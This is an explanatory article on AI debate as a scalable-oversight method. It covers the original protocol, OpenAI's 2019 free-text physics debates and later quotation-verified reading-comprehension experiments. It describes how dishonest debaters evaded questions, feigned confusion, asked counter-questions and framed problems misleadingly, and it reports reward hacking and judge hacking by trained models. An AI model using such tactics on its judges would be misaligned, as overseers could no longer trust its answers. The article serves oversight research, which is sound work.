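# Why free-text AI debate fails, and how debate protocols restrict what debaters may do

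## What AI debate is and what its format has to achieve

AI safety via debate is a method for training AI systems to give true answers to questions that their supervisors cannot check directly. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a judge who knows less than either of them picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. The judge can be a person or a weaker AI model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), and groups at Google DeepMind, New York University and the UK AI Security Institute have since tested it or worked on its theory.

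AI debate addresses a problem with how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and training makes the model produce more of the kind they rate highly. This works only if raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. In *Writeup*, an account of debate research at OpenAI in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare this kind of training to hiring a physicist and paying them according to how good their answers look to a layperson, which encourages lazy and incorrect answers. They also mention an AI agent in a 3D simulator that learned the wrong behaviour because that behaviour looked right in the flat video clip the human rater saw.

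Replacing the rater with an AI model does not remove the weakness. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge and only source of reward. The reward kept rising, but the share of correct answers peaked and then fell, because the model had learned to give wrong answers that the judge would accept. Researchers call this reward hacking, and they use the term "scalable oversight" for the wider problem of supervising systems that know more than their supervisors.

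Irving and colleagues arrived at debate by asking how much help a supervisor needs. A person can demonstrate some tasks, and can recognise success at others without being able to perform them (a robot's backflip, for example). On harder tasks, the flaws in an answer are too subtle for the person to notice, but the person may understand them once somebody points them out. The criticism may itself be wrong, so somebody has to be able to rebut it, and somebody else has to be able to challenge the rebuttal. In a debate, this exchange continues until it reaches something the person can judge.

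### The game proposed in 2018

The original game has five steps:

1. Both players receive a question.
2. Each player states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The players take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which player gave the most true and useful information.
5. One player's gain is the other's loss, which makes the game zero-sum.

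Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on holiday. The first player says Alaska and the second says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would choose it. The first player objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If the first player has no further answer, Bali wins. If the first player switched from Alaska to Hawaii partway through, they would lose, because Bali was already enough to defeat Alaska.

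This debate leaves out beaches, prices and most of what one could say about either place. All the points and counterpoints that bear on the question form a tree far too large for a judge to read, and a debate follows a single path through it. If the debaters are strong, that path is still good evidence about the tree, because a debater who knew of a better line of argument would have taken it. Similarly, an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching them play one game. In an idealised mathematical version of debate, a judge with modest computing power can settle questions far beyond what it could check alone.

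The players learn by self-play, in which copies of one model compete and the model improves from the results. Neither player has to lie, because each may defend any answer it likes. The hope is that honest answers win more often, so that training pushes the model towards them. That hope depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical matter.

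Irving and colleagues' first test was small, but it showed how much a single rule can matter. Two players saw an image of a handwritten digit, and the judge, an image classifier, saw only the six pixels they revealed. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When one player argued for the true digit and the other tried to mislead the judge, the honest player won on 74.4% of images. When the liar also had to name its false digit at the start and stick to it, the honest player won on 88.9%, even though Irving and colleagues credited the liar with a win if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. Without that commitment, the liar could fit its story to the pixels already revealed. Neither player could misreport a pixel, though, which was an important advantage for the honest player, since players who argue in words can misreport nearly anything.

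### Training and answering

Debate is primarily a training method. After training, the system can state its answer without holding a debate. Beth Barnes, who worked on the OpenAI experiments, said in an interview with Daniel Filan that reading one debate would prove little, because the winner's answer deserves trust only if the loser argued competently and raised the criticisms that mattered. Training over many debates is supposed to produce such opponents. She added that people need not judge every round, since a separate model can learn to imitate their verdicts.

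The experiment by Kenton and colleagues shows how this works with a current model. One copy writes a solution to a mathematics problem and another writes a critique of it. A weaker judge, which stays fixed during training, votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. If six votes favour the solution, its author receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. The researchers used the answer key only to measure accuracy. Peak accuracy on problems held back from training was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the answer key. The gain of about two points is small. It is more useful that accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop.

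The word "debate" also refers to methods in which several models answer a question by discussing it and settling on a joint answer. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) reports that such discussion among small language models beat a single model by 3.3 percentage points on school mathematics problems and by 6.6 on a broad test of knowledge. The advantage disappeared against a majority vote of nine independent answers, which took no more compute to generate. This is a reason to doubt that discussion is worth the compute as a way of answering questions, but it has little bearing on debate as a source of training rewards, where what matters is whether the judge rewards the right player.

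### The players and the comparison conditions

Experimenters who want to know whether honesty wins usually assign an honest debater to defend the correct answer and a dishonest debater to defend a worse one. Assigning sides matters with human debaters because, if left to choose, they may tell the truth out of habit, and the experiment then wouldn't test the rules against a determined liar. The transcript is the part of the exchange that the judge sees. It can omit much of what the debaters produce. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, both debaters reason privately before they write, and neither the judge nor the opponent sees that reasoning.

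Researchers measure what the opponent contributes by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system or human expert argues to the judge unopposed. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF. The consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, and the judge can ask questions but has no second expert to consult. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison on scientific and technological topics that few members of the public know well. Reading a debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left accuracy about the same (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The judges chose between two statements, so 57.6% is still close to the 50% expected from guessing.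 Results were mixed for AI judges weaker than the debaters.

Variants of consultancy control for different factors in comparisons with debate. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend, so the comparison isn't skewed by making a model defend an answer it would never have given. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes double consultancy, in which the judge reads a speech for each side but neither speaker has seen the other's. Any advantage debate has over double consultancy must therefore come from refutation.

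Much recent work uses an asymmetric form called proposer–critic debate, in which one player offers a solution and the other argues against it. Kenton and colleagues use this setup, for example. Which player is honest depends on whether the solution is correct. If it is, a critic rewarded for getting it rejected is the dishonest debater.

### What a format fixes

A debate format sets who may write, what they may write, when and how much, and what the judge has to decide. In the debates that Michael and colleagues ran about short stories, both debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time and then took turns. Each turn could be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 characters of verbatim quotations from a story the judge had not read. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to accept a small penalty for another round. Changing any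 of these rules might help a different player.

The choice with the widest consequences is what a turn may contain. In a free-text debate, debaters may write anything in a turn, sometimes within a length limit. In a structured debate, each turn must be one of a few permitted moves, such as stating a claim, objecting to one, conceding or asking a question.

For example, suppose the question is whether a bullet fired horizontally over level ground lands later than one dropped from the same height at the same moment, ignoring air resistance. The honest debater answers that they land at the same time, while the dishonest debater answers that the fired bullet lands later because it travels farther.

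If debaters can write free text, the honest debater might ask whether a longer path takes more time even for something that moves faster. The dishonest debater can reply that the question is too vague to answer, that a rifle bullet travels hundreds of metres while the dropped one travels a metre and a half, and that the honest debater hasn't explained where all that extra travel goes. This reply leaves the question unanswered and gives the judge a new puzzle.

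When the protocol allows only certain moves, the dishonest debater must split its argument into separate claims. The first is that the fired bullet travels a longer path, and the second is that anything that travels a longer path takes longer to arrive. The honest debater objects to the second claim because a faster object can make up the distance. The dishonest debater must then concede the objection or challenge it. If it concedes, the objection becomes part of its own argument, which no longer supports its conclusion. If it challenges, the next round covers only the claim about longer paths, and a judge who knows no physics can settle it by thinking of a car on a long road and a bicycle on a short one.

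### Why honesty has to win by the rules

In the bullet example, the honest debater does not need to be the better writer. Barnes and colleagues made this the test for any format, which must give honest strategies a "fundamental, systematic advantage". They wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate, and participants to feel that dishonest answers were at a basic disadvantage.

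That standard is much harder to meet than a modest average gain over consultancy, but it is needed because of self-play. Both debaters are copies of one model, so the dishonest side is as fluent and cunning as the honest side. An experiment in which honest players won by writing more clearly would reveal little about debate after training, when dishonest debaters write just as clearly. Training also reinforces whatever wins. A dishonest trick that appears in one debate in fifty barely changes the average, but if it works reliably, training pushes the model to use it in the other forty-nine.

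In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) state the requirement in game-theoretic terms: when both debaters play their best strategies, no dishonest answer should score higher than an honest one. They add that this must hold for debaters with realistic computing power, since an honest strategy is useless if no trainable model could carry it out.

Rules alone cannot achieve all of this, because the judge has to be good enough to use them. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes debate as an amplifier that could extend a strong judge's reasoning and magnify a weak judge's biases. Debaters can win by exploiting the judge's errors instead of being right, a failure known as judge hacking. Kenton and colleagues report some of the most encouraging results so far, but they think judge hacking is probably the default outcome of debate training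 unless the rules restrict the debaters.

### Deciding on one flaw

The rules can at least make the judge's job easier. Weighing two complete cases against each other takes roughly the expertise that the judge lacks. A case for a false answer may consist of nine true claims and one false one, and as a whole it can look as good as the case for the true answer. Checking a single claim is easier, and the debaters can find the claim worth checking.

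For this reason, Irving and colleagues let a debater win by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments, however many the opponent has made. Competitive debating between people, by contrast, penalises a speaker who leaves any argument unanswered. Barnes described the logic to Filan as a search, in which one debater has a tree of claims supporting its answer and the other looks through the tree for a faulty claim. If a capable opponent has searched the whole tree and the claim it attacks is sound, the judge has grounds for trusting the claims that nobody discussed. If the claim is faulty, the argument fails and the judge doesn't need to understand the rest.

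The judge still has to check the claim. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested proposer–critic debate on programming and logic problems, using five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge. In three pairings, the judge was more accurate with the critic than under consultancy, mainly because it endorsed fewer wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection as if it were testimony instead of verifying it. Five pairings are too few to separate these two causes, but either would be enough to stop the critic from helping.

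The one-flaw rule also fits some arguments badly. When a conclusion rests on many weak pieces of evidence, refuting one may hardly weaken it, and a judge who treated that refutation as decisive would be wrong. Human judges may also give a refutation too little weight. Irving and colleagues worry that someone who has heard one emotionally convincing point and one misleading point will go on believing the convincing one after the misleading one is refuted. For the rule to work at all, the honest debater must be able to bring the debate to the flaw and keep it there, which it often could not do in OpenAI's early free-text debates.

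## How dishonest debaters won in an open text field

The claim that free-text debate fails comes from a small research effort at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving did most of the work, with people playing the AI debaters. They reasoned that if a format can't get human experts to give a layperson honest answers, it probably won't get them from AI systems either. They started with free text and expected to revise the rules many times. They would run debates, look for a dishonest tactic that had worked, describe it as exactly as they could, and design a rule against it.

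### The questions, the debaters and the judges

In each debate, two people who understood a physics problem argued before a judge who did not. The problems came from *Thinking Physics*, L. C. Epstein's book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but a firm grasp of the concepts. The team also tried questions about a text that only the debaters could read in full. They settled on physics because it made the judge reason with unfamiliar and confusing ideas, as a judge of advanced AI systems would have to.

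Good questions were hard to find. The debaters had to answer them correctly and reliably, attentive judges had to get them wrong often, and no single argument could be enough to prove the right answer. A question about slinkies caused trouble because videos showed what the toy did, but nobody on the team could find a convincing explanation of why. Other questions failed when someone building the dishonest case noticed that the wording was loose and that the supposedly wrong answer was reasonable.

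The team kept using a question about icebergs floating in water. A physics forum user, neorich, describes the book's version in *icebergs in baths what happens to water level*. Three baths are full to the brim, and each holds an iceberg. The first iceberg contains an air bubble, the second a pocket of unfrozen water, and the third a railway spike. When the icebergs melt, the first two baths stay exactly full and the level in the third goes down.

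A floating object pushes aside its own weight of water. Melted ice weighs the same as the iceberg did, so it fills the space the iceberg took up. The spike is different because it sinks once the ice has gone, and then pushes aside only its own volume. Even after reading the book's explanation, neorich argued that the level in the first bath should drop, because the air in the bubble has weight and then escapes. A judge is in a worse position than neorich, because they have only the debate to go on and one debater is trying to mislead them.

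The debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, about three or four short sentences, with no rules about what a statement had to do. The original plan was to show the transcripts to many workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and compare their accuracy with two baselines. The easier baseline was judges' accuracy before reading anything, and the harder one was their accuracy after reading a single explanation, which might support the right or the wrong answer.

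The team gave up this plan, partly because even carefully screened workers rushed through the task. They switched to judges they describe as very smart and motivated, who could interact with the debaters and spent about an hour on the task. The debates still did not work reliably, so careless reading was unlikely to explain the failures. The team then stopped looking for a statistical edge over the baselines and aimed for 90% correct verdicts, a stricter target that was also quicker to check.

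### The tactics

In a free-text debate, an honest debater who has found the flawed step can only ask the opponent to discuss it. Barnes and colleagues found that the opponent had many ways to refuse.

The simplest tactic was to ignore the question and write about something else, which people often fail to notice. *The Artful Dodger*, by Rogers and Norton, reports four studies of speakers who did this. Listeners often missed the switch when the two questions were similar, apparently because they were forming an opinion of the speaker instead of checking the answer against the question. They also preferred a speaker who answered the wrong question fluently to one who answered the right question haltingly. They were more likely to notice the switch when the question was kept in view. A debate transcript keeps every question in view, but after a few turns it contains many questions, and the judge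 has to remember which ones are still unanswered.

A dishonest debater can appear cooperative while pretending not to understand a question. The honest debater then has to use a turn to restate it, and the dishonest debater has conceded nothing. The judge can't easily penalise this, because honest debaters sometimes misunderstand questions too.

A dishonest debater can also say that the question is too badly specified to answer, which shifts the blame to the person who asked it. The complaint is often partly true, since any question short enough to fit in one turn leaves something out. The judge can't tell whether the missing detail matters, because that depends on physics the judge doesn't know.

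When the dishonest debater replies to a question with a new question, it puts the honest debater on the defensive. If the honest debater answers, the discussion moves away from the flaw. If the honest debater presses the original question instead, the judge sees two people refusing to answer each other. In her interview with Filan, Barnes described a similar move, in which the dishonest debater responds to a criticism by claiming that the real problem is in the critic's argument.

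In many debates, though, each side mostly repeated its most compelling point in slightly different words. This helps the dishonest debater, because an argument for a false conclusion can have a very compelling part. In the two-bullet example, the fired bullet does travel farther. Each time the dishonest debater repeats this, the judge hears something true, and nobody examines the mistaken step from distance to time.

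### An exchange about an iceberg of uneven density

Barnes and colleagues published a short exchange that shows several of these tactics in a single turn. The honest debater first notes a point on which the two sides agree, then asks the opponent to imagine that the ice froze unevenly, so that its density varies within the iceberg. The honest debater asks whether the water level would still stay the same after melting, however the density varied.

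The dishonest debater replies by asking what "the density varying" means, and whether the question is about a case where the iceberg's overall density stays constant. The dishonest debater then asks why the honest debater gives the same answer for "A" and "W" (presumably the icebergs containing air and water) when their densities are different.

According to the team, the dishonest debater did not want to answer, feigned confusion to gain time and added a question to take control of the discussion. The team printed the exchange to show these tactics and did not discuss the physics, which explains why the question was worth avoiding. An iceberg with an air bubble is an extreme case of an iceberg with uneven density. If the debater had said that the water level stays the same, they would almost have conceded that the bubble makes no difference. If they had said that the level changes, they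 would have had to explain why moving weight around inside a floating object should alter how much water it pushes aside. A judge could have tested that idea by picturing sailors moving cargo around a ship.

The dishonest debater avoids both outcomes with this reply. The request for a definition is unnecessary, since the honest debater had just explained what was varying. The point about overall density doesn't affect the answer, though it sounds careful, because any iceberg that floats melts into its own weight of water. The return question is the most damaging part because it presupposes that a difference in density should lead to a difference in water level, which is the claim the honest debater was asking the opponent to defend or give up. Putting that assumption in a question lets the dishonest debater use it without defending it.

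The evasive reply took about 240 characters. To recover, the honest debater has to explain why overall density is irrelevant, answer the return question and ask the original question again. All this has to fit into 350 characters and make sense to a judge who may have thought overall density was a reasonable thing to ask about.

### True statements in a misleading framework

Barnes and colleagues noticed that one debater sometimes gained control of the framework, meaning how the debate broke the problem into parts. A dishonest debater could then win without dodging anything, by choosing the wrong breakdown and filling it in with statements that were each true but together led to a false answer.

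The iceberg with the air bubble can illustrate this. Suppose the dishonest debater proposes to work out the water level by listing what takes up room below the waterline. Part of the bubble is down there, and its air escapes when the ice melts. The submerged ice also shrinks as it turns to water. The debater concludes that less room is taken up below the waterline than before, so the level must fall.

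Every statement about the bubble and the ice is true, but the conclusion is false. The list covers what leaves the space below the waterline but omits the meltwater that enters it from the ice above. This meltwater exactly makes up the difference. The honest debater has no false statement to attack, so they have to object to the method after the judge has followed it through several steps and found each one correct. With the iceberg, a single sentence about the ice above the water might be enough. On a question where the judge has no relevant everyday experience, the honest debater may first have to teach a different way of thinking about the problem.

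In the team's experience, debates seemed to go worse when the honest debater could only attack a compelling dishonest case than when the honest debater built a case. This complicates the idea of debate as a search for one flaw, because an honest debater who only looks for flaws lets the opponent decide how the judge sees the problem. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, raised the related worry with the team that attacking and defending are known to be unequal tasks in American policy debate. The team responded by looking for rules that treated both sides alike, under which both debaters would write at the same time, make a positive case and be able to attack the other's.

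### Why better judges did not solve the problem

Most of these tactics work because free-text debate doesn't require debaters to answer each other. An unanswered question has no consequence unless the judge notices it, remembers it and understands why it mattered. Barnes and colleagues report that judges struggled to track which objections the debaters had dealt with. A judge who has lost track can still compare how convincing the two sides sounded overall, but this favours the side with the better story, and debate was meant to make that comparison unnecessary.

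Filan asked Barnes whether judges missed the evasions just because of limited human comprehension. Barnes thought there was more to the problem. If two physicists discuss a problem that a listener doesn't understand at all, and each says the other has made a mistake, the listener can't tell by reading closely which accusation to look into. The debaters know which mistake is real, but free text gives the judge no way to use that knowledge. This fits what happened when the team brought in better judges, who had more time and ability but still had to guess which part of the argument to examine.

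Barnes also told Filan that she worried about draws as much as dishonest wins, because a method that keeps producing draws is unusable. If a dishonest debater can reliably use evasion to leave the judge undecided, even without convincing them of the wrong answer, honest and dishonest play earn about the same reward, and training doesn't favour honesty.

A length limit alone does not prevent any of this. The free-text turns were already limited to 350 characters, and the reply about uneven density was shorter than that. Short turns may even help an evasive debater, because asking a question usually takes fewer words than answering one.

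Banning individual tactics is not promising either. In *The analysis of political equivocation by British political leaders*, Bull draws on research into televised interviews and Prime Minister's Questions to identify 43 techniques for not replying to a question. If a rule banned only the handful that the OpenAI team noticed, a determined debater could use many others, and somebody would still have to decide whether each reply was an evasion. It is simpler to specify what a turn must contain, so that failing to respond to an objection has an automatic result.

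### How strong the evidence is

The evidence for this is informal. Barnes and colleagues published no win rates for free-text debate and did not report how often each tactic appeared or succeeded. In the interview with Filan, Barnes called "experiments" "a slightly strong word" for the work and described it as fiddling around with people who pretended to be the models. After the early crowd-worker trials, the team relied mostly on its own members and a few contractors, and in at least one later debate Barnes played both sides.

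The team looked for the easiest problems on which debate should have worked but didn't. This is a sensible way to find faults in a set of rules, but it can't show how often free-text debate would fail on ordinary questions.

Free-text debate "failed" in the sense that the team became convinced it would not reach the 90% target. They did not report that judges did worse after reading a debate than after reading a single explanation, although their original design would have measured this. Free-text debate could have fallen well short of the target and still worked better than one expert arguing unopposed. Later experiments with human and AI debaters made that comparison.

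The 90% target at least used the right kind of measure. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) criticises debate research for ranking protocols by how much they improve a judge's accuracy over consultancy, and proposes comparing what agents gain by telling the truth with what they gain by deceiving. When every debate has one honest and one dishonest debater, the share of correct verdicts is also the honest side's win rate, so the target comes close to the proposed comparison. A published figure would therefore have been especially useful.

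Using human debaters could bias the findings in either direction. A trained model might evade questions more inventively than a physics enthusiast, and it would have had thousands of debates in which to learn what works. But the honest side would have had the same practice and might have learned to ask questions that are harder to dodge. Barnes and colleagues acknowledged that a format that withstood every human attempt to break it might still fail against superhuman debaters.

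The published exchange is still enough to show that a debater can avoid a damaging question with little penalty, and the explanation of why this works doesn't depend on sample size. The 2019 work leaves open how much evasion lowers accuracy and how much of that loss any particular rule would recover. The team did not run free-text and structured debates on the same questions with the same judges, so they could not measure the improvement.

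The team concluded that the rules had to change. They considered formal styles of argument, commitments made in advance and several ways of restricting a debate to one part of an argument. These made it harder to avoid the subject, but a debater who had to defend a specific claim could instead shift what the claim meant. By the time of the write-up, the team favoured a format of claims and objections, with cross-examination to deal with shifting meanings. Barnes later told Filan that the team thought the rule changes had fixed the failure to focus on the right point.

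That judgement also came before any large adversarial test. In August 2020, Barnes posted a public call for people who knew physics well and were good at argument and deception to play the dishonest debater under the new rules. Judges would have five minutes for the final round. She expected honest debaters to win if they understood why their answer was good and had practised the honest strategy. OpenAI offered $30 an hour to people willing to train as honest debaters, and asked for at least five hours a week over two months or more.

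## Checkable quotations and the accuracy of lightly structured debates

The strongest evidence against OpenAI's verdict on free text comes from later experiments, run between 2022 and 2024 by groups at New York University, Anthropic and University College London. Debaters argued in ordinary prose and did not have to answer objections. In the most successful of these experiments, human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time. The groups did add one restricted move, which let debaters show the judge quotations, guaranteed to be exact, from a story the judge had not read.

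### How the check works

All these experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Most of the researchers used only the harder questions, which people usually got wrong after skimming the story for 45 seconds but got right with unlimited time. They kept two of the four options, the correct answer and a tempting wrong one, and assigned one to each debater.

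Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave AI debaters a quotation tool that works in four steps:

1. The debater, which has the whole story, writes its argument and puts any quoted words between tags.
2. A program searches the story for the same words.
3. If the program finds a match, it marks the quotation as verified. Otherwise it marks it as unverified.
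4. The judge reads the argument with these marks, under instructions to trust only verified quotations.

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes a version that requires a strict match, so a quotation with an accidental copying error is marked the same way as an invented one. In Michael and colleagues' debates, a side panel also listed the quotations in story order, which helped the judge see how they fitted together.

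The check stops a debater from inventing evidence. Khan and colleagues warn that without it, a dishonest debater could make up a different story in which its own answer was correct. The honest debater could protest, but the judge would then hear two debaters accuse each other of making things up. Software settles that dispute without requiring any expertise from the judge, provided the judge heeds the marks. Some AI judges believed unverified quotations even though they were instructed not to.

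A debater can still choose quotations selectively or misinterpret them. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gives a good example, in which the question asks what an alien ship is most concerned about. The right answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to the bounty hunters pursuing them. The writers defending the two answers quoted the same line, in which the ship's machine says that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The dishonest writer added that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed.

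Every quoted word is genuine, but the sentence that follows contains the false step. The honest side pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters. That is a strong objection, but a few quoted lines can't prove that something is missing from a whole story. The honest side did better by quoting a line in which the machine says its masters only want to question and examine the passengers.

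The remedy for selective quotation is therefore an opponent who has read the same story and can quote what the first debater left out. The judges' errors in the experiment by Khan and colleagues suggest that this helps. In consultancy, 74% of wrong verdicts involved a dishonest consultant from whom the judge could not extract the key evidence. In debate, the most common cause was that the honest debater chose poor quotations, which accounted for 67% of wrong verdicts. In 26%, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations.

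### Early experiments in which prose did not help

The first of these experiments had discouraging results. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with one to three snippets from the story. The judges, 194 workers on Mechanical Turk, had 90 seconds per question, during which they could skim the story and click on a snippet to see it in context.

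The workers judged some questions with the story alone, some with the story and the snippets, and some with the arguments as well. They did worst with the story alone and best with the story and snippets but no arguments.

One possible reason was that the two writers had not replied to each other. The two-turn experiment added counter-arguments, used 16 judges selected for their performance in a pilot, and allowed up to five minutes for each judgement. Judges were right 74.8% of the time with the story and snippets, 72.8% with arguments added, and 72.2% with counter-arguments. These differences were not statistically significant. The arguments also gave no advantage when judges had a stronger incentive to abstain if unsure.

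The judges who saw no arguments still saw quotations that both sides had chosen. The experiments therefore tested whether adding arguments to these quotations helped, and there was no sign that it did. Later researchers often list these results as evidence against debate, but the results concern only the effect of adding arguments.

Khan and colleagues later found something similar with an AI judge. They ran debates with quotations only, with prose only, and with both. The judge was least accurate with prose alone, because dishonest debaters could lie more easily, and much more accurate with quotations alone than with both. They kept the prose in their main experiment because it was more natural for human readers. These results give some support to the OpenAI team's complaint about free text, although readers usually cite the study for the opposite conclusion.

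### Hiding the story from the judge

Michael and colleagues got a better result after they hid the story completely. Their 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debate team, and they excluded questions that one or two sentences of the story could settle. Human judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds, compared with 4.0 for consultancies, and revealed only 3.5% of the story.

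The 10-point difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). The comparison was also not perfectly controlled, because the team introduced consultancy partway through data collection and the set of participants changed over the months.

Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human experts. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new material per round as people did and often repeated itself. It was also bad at deceiving judges, so an opponent had little to add. In consultancy, judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one.

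Khan and colleagues made the AI debaters more persuasive. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of its argument, and a model standing in for the judge picked the most convincing. Debates lasted three rounds. In an experiment with 21 human judges and 47 questions, accuracy was 88% with debate and 78% with consultancy. In a separate experiment with 24 questions, people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

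Michael and colleagues suggested three reasons why these debates helped when the earlier ones had not: the debates continued until the judge was ready to decide, the judge could ask questions, and the judge could not skim the story. Later results count against the first two. Khan and colleagues ran debates of a fixed length, and their judges were just as accurate when they could not ask questions. The remaining explanations are that the story was hidden from the judge and that the baseline changed. A judge working with a consultant sees quotations chosen by one side, while Parrish and colleagues had given every judge who saw quotations a selection from both sides.

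### Training the debaters

Selecting the best of 16 attempts is a weak substitute for training. At Anthropic, Radhakrishnan used reinforcement learning to train versions of Claude 2 to debate. Earlier models had failed to engage with their opponents, so each debater wrote a single statement without seeing the other side's. Radhakrishnan also trained the judge, using the correct answers, and its accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge trained on the same questions without seeing any arguments stayed at about 67%.

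In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to debate by practising against itself. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts. Training favoured speeches that left the judge more confident in the debater's side. The debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%. Judge accuracy rose by four percentage points, although the debater's rewards never depended on the correct answers.

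| Experiment | Debaters | Judges | Question and answers only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | people | people | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | people | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | people | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Radhakrishnan | trained Claude 2 | trained Claude 2 | 67% | – | 78% |
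| Arnesen and colleagues | trained Llama 3 8B | trained GPT-4-Turbo | – | 68% | 77% |

The largest gap in the table, between 54% and 76%, arises partly because the judge agrees too readily. Arnesen and colleagues point out that GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Suppose half of 100 consultants are wrong and the judge disagrees with only ten. Even if all ten are wrong, the judge reaches only 60 correct verdicts. Debate avoids this problem because a judge can't agree with both sides. With a judge trained to be less agreeable, the gap between debate and consultancy fell to nine points.

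Most of those nine points had little to do with refutation. Accuracy was 72% when the judge scored a consultant for each side separately and combined the results, and 75% in double consultancy, where the two sides cannot reply to each other. Debate added only two more points, and debates with one speech per side were as accurate as debates with two.

The debaters appeared to refute each other. In one printed debate about why a family is travelling through space, each side quotes a relative's words and then accuses the other of misinterpreting them. A judge who hasn't read the story has little basis for choosing between those accusations. Training had a clearer effect on the amount of evidence, with the trained debater's speeches containing 96% more quoted words.

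This does not fit well with the original theory, in which honesty should win because debaters can refute false claims. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that an opponent may instead help by making superficial tricks less rewarding during training. Their consultants learned to repeat themselves and quote less, and were less reliable than the debaters at staying persuasive with a different judge.

### Why Anthropic and New York University chose simpler rules

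Sam Bowman and Tamera Lanham's draft research agenda for Anthropic and New York University, which Radhakrishnan quotes, dropped nearly all of OpenAI's 2020 rules on claims, objections and cross-examination. Two debaters defend two given answers in a single transcript, and the judge evaluates the whole argument. The debaters choose how to argue and learn what convinces the judge, while the judge learns from questions with known answers which habits of argument to reward.

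Bowman and Lanham expected this kind of debate to be less brittle than one that depends on a single claim, where one slip by the honest debater can lose the whole debate. Michael and colleagues saw honest debaters misread the story, and in 8% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had said something false and been caught. For this reason they did not tell judges to vote automatically against anyone caught in a lie. Judges usually did so anyway, which is some evidence that useful norms can develop without a rule.

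In the simpler format, the judge has to follow a complete argument, so Bowman and Lanham accepted that settling some questions would take enormous effort and settling others might be impossible. They allowed a debate to end undecided if neither side made a clear case, partly to protect the judge from obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can find the flaw. But a losing debater can then aim for a draw, as Barnes had feared.

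Debaters also did not reliably develop the habit of answering objections. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges used a five-point scale to rate how well debaters engaged with their opponents, and gave people 2.5 and GPT-4 1.6. The honest debater's failure to respond contributed to 21% of the wrong verdicts in that experiment's human debates, and to 26% of those that Khan and colleagues examined. Michael and colleagues still recommended keeping free text, and proposed that judges set their own requirements, such as that debaters respond to every claim.

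### Questions with nothing to quote

The judge cannot see the story but could answer the question after reading it, and each verified quotation supplies part of the text. When Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo the whole story, it was right 92.5% of the time, so it had the ability to judge these questions and lacked only the story's text.

In OpenAI's physics debates, by contrast, a judge could have the relevant textbook page and still not see why an air bubble makes no difference to the water level. Matching a quotation to its source cannot confirm a step in that reasoning. Khan and colleagues suggest that other subjects could use other kinds of checkable evidence, such as simulators for mathematics and experimental data for physics. These would help with disputes over a calculation or a measurement, but less when the debaters agree on the facts and disagree about what follows from them.

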